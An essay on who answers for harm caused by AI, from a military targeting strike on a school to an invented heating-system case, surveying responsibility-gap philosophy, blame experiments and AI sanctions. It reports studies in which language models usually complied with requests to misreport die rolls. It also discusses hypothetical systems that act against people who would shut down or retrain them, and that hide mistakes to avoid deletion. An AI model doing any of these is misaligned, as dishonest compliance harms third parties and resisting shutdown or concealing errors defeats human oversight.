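Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something other than AI may have caused the fall.

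Most proposed targets are presumably correct, which also makes the wrong ones harder to notice. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Someone reviewing targets that are nearly all genuine bases is likewise poorly prepared to notice a school among them.

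None of these experiments tested military staff choosing real targets. The closest is probably a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in which 9,000 members of the public in nine countries identified aircraft with help from a person or an AI. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it. Maven had more than 100,000 users by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and many of them must be fairly new to it.

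### What the law and US policy require

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military gain, and take feasible precautions. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, adds that commanders must decide in good faith on the information available at the time. These duties apply whether or not commanders use AI, and an honest mistake is not automatically a crime.

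The dispute over Minab is therefore about what checking was feasible. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in 2023, tells commanders to presume that an object is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. An American officer could reply that the database indicated the building was military. That defence is weak because the US had time to check. The building could not move and had been on file for years, and the US chose when to start the war.

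US policy on human control is looser than officials' assurances suggest. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each target. It also covers weapons, whereas Maven is software that advises people. Vice President Vance has said that military personnel must keep the final say, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*. Neither the directive nor his statement specifies how much time or information those personnel should have.

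### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people who operate automated systems can take the blame when something goes wrong, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Investigators faulted both the driver and Uber's weak safety management. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

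The people most directly involved in the Minab strike were whoever approved the target and whoever launched the missiles. They probably did not choose the pace of the attack, cut the civilian-harm teams or decide which databases to connect. If the Pentagon blamed only them, its claim that a human always decides would mainly protect the people who made those choices.

Elish's argument does not excuse every operator. A reviewer who had a recent photograph of the playground but approved the strike without looking at it would deserve blame, like a lawyer who files citations without looking them up. The published evidence does not show whether any reviewer had such a photograph.

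### The case for command responsibility

Commanders have a better claim to be in control. They choose which system to use, how many targets to strike in a day, who reviews them and when to stop. They can make these decisions in advance, with advice, instead of in 86 seconds. Robert Sparrow's worry that nobody can fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does is less pressing here, because people made all of these choices.

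Commanders did not create the faulty record. An official told Egypt Independent that the failures went back years and involved several layers. Cooper inherited the database and may have known no more about the school than the reviewers did. This is a good defence against personal blame for the error, but a weaker defence of a decision to strike 1,000 targets in a day without finding out how old the records were.

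Commanders didn't write the software either. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and it has reportedly caught some already. Palantir could probably have built it earlier. But Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and therefore don't get them. Not asking is again a decision by senior people.

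In criminal law, "command responsibility" has a narrower meaning. A commander is liable for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. If the reviewers honestly believed they were approving an attack on a base, perhaps no subordinate committed a crime, and prosecutors would have to show that the commander's own decisions were criminal. That is also difficult, because lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court.

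Commanders can still answer in other ways, as a 1999 case that didn't involve AI shows. American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had mistaken the building for an arms agency, and the databases that should have caught the mistake had the wrong address for the embassy. The US apologised, explained the error and paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families. The CIA gave the heaviest penalty to someone close to the mistake, a mid-level officer whom it dismissed, and reprimanded six others, including managers.

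The families in Minab have received no such explanation. They also have little chance of winning damages in an American court, because the government is generally immune from claims over combat, and courts have often extended that protection to its contractors. Any compensation therefore depends mainly on the government that carried out the strike.

Commanders could at least make sure they learn of errors in time to prevent more. Lewis thinks the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the results afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine decides. Hudson notes that no rule requires the US military to pause and order an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the US had hit the school, according to Torpey, and American forces went on to strike about 12,000 more targets.

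## Whether responsibility requires a mind

In most of the cases so far, a person or company could in principle answer for what the AI did. Since 2004, some philosophers have argued that a machine that learns can do harm that it would be unfair to blame anyone for. They call this a responsibility gap.

An invented case makes it easier to compare the arguments. A housing association installs an AI system that controls the heating in 300 flats and keeps learning how to reduce energy use. In January it finds that it can save a lot of energy by turning off the radiators in flats where its sensors detect no movement. It turns off the heating of an 84-year-old tenant who is lying in bed with flu, and she gets hypothermia and spends two weeks in hospital. The developer had tested the system for two winters, the housing association had followed the instructions, and nobody at either had foreseen this.

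### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people normally divide responsibility for a machine. If the machine works as the manual describes, the operator is responsible for what happens, because she can learn from the manual what it will do, which gives her control over it. Otherwise, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is solely responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

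No manual can list everything a machine will do if it keeps learning. Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because guarding them would be too great a burden. The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and Sparrow compares blaming them for what the system chose after learning from experience to blaming parents for what their grown children do. An officer who orders an artillery strike accepts that shells may go astray, but the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less the officer controls whom it kills.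 Sparrow also thinks that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and that it is hard to imagine a robot suffering from lost wages or imprisonment.

The two papers share this argument:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it, and knew or should have known enough to foresee it.
2. When a machine acts on what it has learned for itself, no person has enough control or knowledge.
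3. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
4. So machines can do harm for which it is unfair to blame anyone.

Sparrow adds that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons. He doubts that having a person approve targets would solve the problem for long, because combat would become too fast for people, and the person would still rely on what the machine reports about the target.

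Most harms that are nobody's fault are not responsibility gaps. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024), a survey of the debate, gives the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's test for one. There is a gap if something with at least minimal agency does the harm, nobody is responsible for it, and a person who had done the same thing would have been. A flood that knocked out the heating would fail this test because a flood is not an agent. The heating system may pass it, since a caretaker who turned off the tenant's radiators because her flat seemed quiet would be to blame.

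### Doing wrong without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a machine without a mind can do wrong, even though it is not responsible for what it does. On their account, something is an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can act without a prompt, and can change the rules it acts by. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. People can judge it by setting a threshold, such as a minimum bedroom temperature of 16°C, and calling the agent bad if it crosses that threshold. Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality" and apply it to animals and organisations too. On this view, people can repair, disconnect or delete a harmful agent without claiming that it deserves blame.

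In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that only beings that can feel can be moral agents. Her zombies are imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. If a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, it will step off. But Véliz doubts that it does so because of the woman's pain, since it has never felt pain and cannot understand what pain is like. She says that without feelings, its values are only items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. She thinks AI systems also lack feelings, so they cannot act for moral reasons.

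| Question about the heating system | Floridi and Sanders | Véliz |
|---|---|---|
| Did it do something morally wrong? | Yes, because it was the source of the harm | No, it went wrong in the way a boiler might |
| Does it deserve blame? | No | No |
| What should happen to it? | Its operators should correct it or shut it down | The same |
| Who might deserve blame? | Any person who meets the usual conditions | The same, but calling the system a wrongdoer may distract from them |

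Most of this disagreement makes no practical difference by William James's test, because both sides would do the same things to the heating system. The exception is Véliz's worry that the people who built and ran the system will escape responsibility.

Véliz's claim that moral agency requires sentience is harder to establish. She cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency, since they can discuss right and wrong without feeling guilt. But psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain, so they are sentient by her definition, even though they lack moral emotions. She also writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm with reasons, only program it. That was truer of the job-screening software of 2021 than it is of current language models, which often change an answer when someone gives them a good reason. Véliz could reply that the reason still doesn't matter to them.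 But her case would then depend entirely on what goes on inside the system, which nobody knows how to test.

### How people assign blame

Experiments suggest that Véliz is right to worry about companies escaping responsibility. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies about sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, because they thought the algorithm had no prejudiced motive. They were also less likely to hold the company legally liable, although the rejected applicants were no better off. People seem to have partly excused the company because the algorithm it chose to use had no mind.

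Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether person or machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore be too lenient about faults in automated cars. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver, but he had been pressing the accelerator, so the verdict is weak evidence of this bias.

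Delegating to a machine can also change what people are willing to do in the first place. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) report 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and instructed it in one of three ways:

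- They wrote explicit rules, such as which number to report when the die showed a two.
- They chose the examples from which the machine would learn.
- They set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, and about 75 per cent were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow. Only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they set a dial that could be turned towards profit. Someone turning the dial can avoid thinking about how the machine will make the money, but someone writing the rule "if two, report six" has to state the lie.

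Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, for either a human agent or a language model. People did not consistently ask for more cheating from models than from human agents. But when asked to cheat as much as possible, most human agents refused, even though complying would have earned them more, while the models usually complied. Explicitly telling a model not to misreport the rolls reduced the cheating but usually did not stop it.

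A human assistant who refuses a dishonest order protects other people from the person giving it, and a business that replaces its assistants with software that complies removes some of that protection. There is still no responsibility gap in these experiments, because someone who turns the dial to maximum profit knows what the machine will probably do and chooses it.

### Did nobody have enough control?

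The argument for a responsibility gap is weakest in its claim that no person has enough control or knowledge. Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning while they work. Many of today's best-known models stop learning before they are released, so their developers can test the same model that customers will use. Such a model can still surprise people, because nobody can test every situation, but its developer has more control than the lift manufacturer in Matthias's example.

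Even when a system keeps learning, its designer can limit what it may do. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, argues that designers keep a strong moral responsibility even for an agent that can rewrite all its own rules. The heating system's developer did not foresee that it would mistake stillness for absence, but anyone who builds a heating system should foresee that it might leave a home too cold. A rule that kept every occupied flat above 16°C would have protected the tenant. According to Da Silva, the philosopher Peter Königs similarly thinks that harm from AI usually results from the recklessness or malice of the people who develop or use it.

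*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the earlier example of the driver with epilepsy to argue that blame does not require control at the moment of harm. It also compares an AI system with a child soldier who kills civilians. Few people would blame the child, but most would blame the officer who gave the child a gun. Sparrow, however, uses the same example to argue that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for what child soldiers do, because their commanders do not control them.

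Most people would probably agree with the chapter about the officer. But Sparrow could reply that recruiting children is wrong even if they never fire a shot, so the officer is already to blame for that. A housing association does nothing wrong by installing well-tested heating controls. The comparison therefore works best when someone took a risk they should not have taken. The chapter accepts that a gap is possible when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Such cases must exist, but they are much rarer than cases in which nobody foresaw exactly how a system would fail.

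### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that someone can be responsible for a harm even when nobody is to blame for it. On his view, a person owes an answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. The parents can ask him to explain what happened, and he has to reply, though "I did my best, but I failed" may be enough.

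In another of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up whenever its sensors detect a clear road, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car crashes one foggy day, and it would not have crashed without both the software and the tyres. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too.

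The programmers, the testers, the safety consultants and the managers who bought the system may all owe the tenant an answer. Kiener points out that nobody can hold that many people to account in practice, but that picking out a few would be arbitrary. He suggests that someone suitably placed can volunteer to take responsibility.

Relying on volunteers seems risky, since the people with the most to explain may be the least willing. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act handles this better by having a company agree in advance to answer for a self-driving car, so the choice of company is not arbitrary. Housing law could similarly make the landlord the tenant's first point of contact for heating systems.

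### What remains after compensation

Suppose the housing association's insurer pays the tenant £15,000, and nobody involved was careless. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks why a gap would matter in a case like this. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* considers two answers: that punishing someone prevents further harm, and that it affirms the victim's worth. It replies that engineers can prevent further harm by repairing the system, and that people can honour a victim in other ways, such as with a funeral.

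Repairs work well for a fault that has already come to light, but the prospect of blame also gives developers a reason to look for the next fault before it hurts someone. Results from Köbis and colleagues suggest that people take less care over what they ask for when a machine works out the details. Strict liability can replace some of the pressure that blame creates, even when nobody deserves to be blamed.

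The funeral example is a weaker reply, because the mourners valued the dead person all along, while a victim may want acknowledgement from the people who harmed them. In the heating case, the tenant could reasonably want to know why her radiators went off, hear an apology, and learn what will stop it from happening to her neighbours. Kiener's kind of answer would give her all of this even if no one deserved blame.

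In *Robots, law and the retribution gap*, Danaher (2016) describes a "retribution gap", in which people want someone punished but nobody deserves it. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, recounts his argument that the public expects the law to deal with its desire for retribution, and may lose trust in the law if there is nobody to punish. Another danger is that the public will blame whoever was closest to the harm, as in a moral crumple zone.

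In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) found some evidence that people want to punish automated agents for causing harm even when they do not think the agents have minds. The more than 3,000 people they surveyed did not expect the punishment to deter anything or to give the agents what they deserved, and were unwilling to let AI own the assets it would need to pay a fine.

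Some philosophers think that people should resist the urge for retribution. Königs argues that other sanctions, aimed at preventing future harm, can satisfy the public's desire for justice. But as Gogoshin notes about a similar reply, showing that a desire is mistaken may not answer Danaher, who is concerned with what people will do if the law frustrates it. The fall in outrage that Bigman and colleagues found suggests instead that people may often react to an algorithm's harm by caring less. In that case, the greater risk is that nobody presses the company for an explanation.

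Danaher has since argued that a responsibility gap is sometimes desirable. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, a doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years. Leaving the choice to a machine would spare her that. But someone still has to choose the machine's rule, and the family of the patient who dies is entitled to ask that person to defend it.

### Making the AI itself answer

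The law could also hold the AI system itself responsible. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) compares AI systems with companies. Both can act in ways that are hard to trace to any one person, and courts already hold companies responsible even though companies do not feel anything.

Da Silva retells an example from List's co-author, Philip Pettit, that shows why this can be useful. A committee of three at an employee-owned firm has to decide whether to cut pay to finance a safety measure. It will do so only if a majority accepts each of three points: the danger is serious, the measure would work, and the staff can afford the cut. Each member rejects a different point, so all three oppose the cut. But every point passes by two votes to one, so the cut goes ahead. An employee who feels wronged has nobody on the committee to blame, since each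 member can say they voted against one of the points. Pettit thinks that in such cases the only way to avoid a gap in responsibility is to hold the firm itself responsible.

This works because the firm has money and people who can change how it behaves. A fine costs the owners money, so they put pressure on the managers. The people who respond to the fine have feelings, even though the company does not. The heating system has no money or members, so the comparison gives little reason to expect that suing it would achieve anything. List suggests making someone else strictly liable for harm caused by AI that does not meet the conditions for responsibility. That seems the better option for today's systems.

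In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving some AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over wrongs. Their argument does not depend on whether the systems are sentient. It concerns future systems that are very capable and have goals their makers did not intend. People would have a reason to shut down or retrain such a system, and if it expected this, it would have a reason to act against them first. The right to earn and keep money would give it something to lose if it did.

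In a hypothetical example, a system can either steal £1 million, after which nobody will trade with it, or earn £100,000 a year for as long as it keeps the law. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the steady income is worth £100,000 / 0.05, or £2 million, so the system gains more by keeping the law. But if it expects its developer to replace it in six months, honest work is worth only about £50,000, far less than the theft. Property rights would therefore make such a system safer only if it also had some assurance about its future, which is a much larger concession than a bank account.

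If the system owned property, victims would also have something to claim, as long as the company behind the system stayed liable too. But none of this would help the tenant, because a heating controller has no use for money.

### Sanctions on a system that can be copied

Most penalties work because the offender is a single person or company with something to lose.

| Sanction | Why it works on people or companies | What it would do to an AI system |
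|---|---|---|
| Fine | They want the money for other things | Nothing, unless the system owns money and has a use for it |
| Prison | People value their freedom and their time | Disconnecting it protects others, but it may experience nothing while it is off |
| Criticism | People feel shame, and companies lose customers | It may change one conversation, with no lasting effect unless the system keeps a memory of it or trains on it |
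| Retraining | No close equivalent | It can remove the fault from every copy |
| Deletion | Companies can lose their existence, and people their lives | It removes one copy, and the others carry on |

Suppose the heating company runs the same software in 40 housing estates. Deleting the copy that harmed the tenant would leave 39 that might do the same thing. Correcting all 40 would protect the other tenants. That is sensible as a repair, but it would be unjust as a punishment because 39 of the copies had hurt nobody.

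Cogley's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that engineers should want military robots to respond to moral criticism and blame, and that there could then be good reasons to punish one. A threat can deter a system only if the system takes the threat into account. But if developers can train a system to avoid fines, they can usually take the simpler route of training it to do what the fines are meant to enforce, such as keeping flats warm. Threats might still help where nobody can list every kind of bad behaviour in advance, but a system that tries to avoid deletion also has a reason to hide its mistakes.

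Sentience matters most for punishment that is meant to hurt. If an AI system cannot suffer, locking it up is, in Véliz's phrase, "mere staging". If it can suffer, people also have obligations to it. Sparrow points out that punishing an innocent machine would then be a serious wrong, and that an army could no longer send robots into battle to spare its soldiers, because losing a robot would matter as much as losing a soldier.

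Nobody can rule out that future AI systems will feel pain. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* imagines a scientist who replaces a person's nerve cells one at a time with microchips that do exactly the same job. It is hard to say if or when the person would stop feeling pain. But the chapter adds that feeling pain would not be enough to make an AI system responsible, just as it is not enough to make a dog responsible. So people might well owe an AI system decent treatment before it could deserve blame for anything.

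Trying to make a system suffer is a poor choice until someone can tell whether it feels anything. The punishment is useless if the system feels nothing, and if it does feel, the punishment may be cruel to something that does not understand what it did. Correcting the heating system or switching it off would protect the tenants either way. If there were a real chance that it could suffer, its operators would also have a reason to choose the gentlest correction that works.
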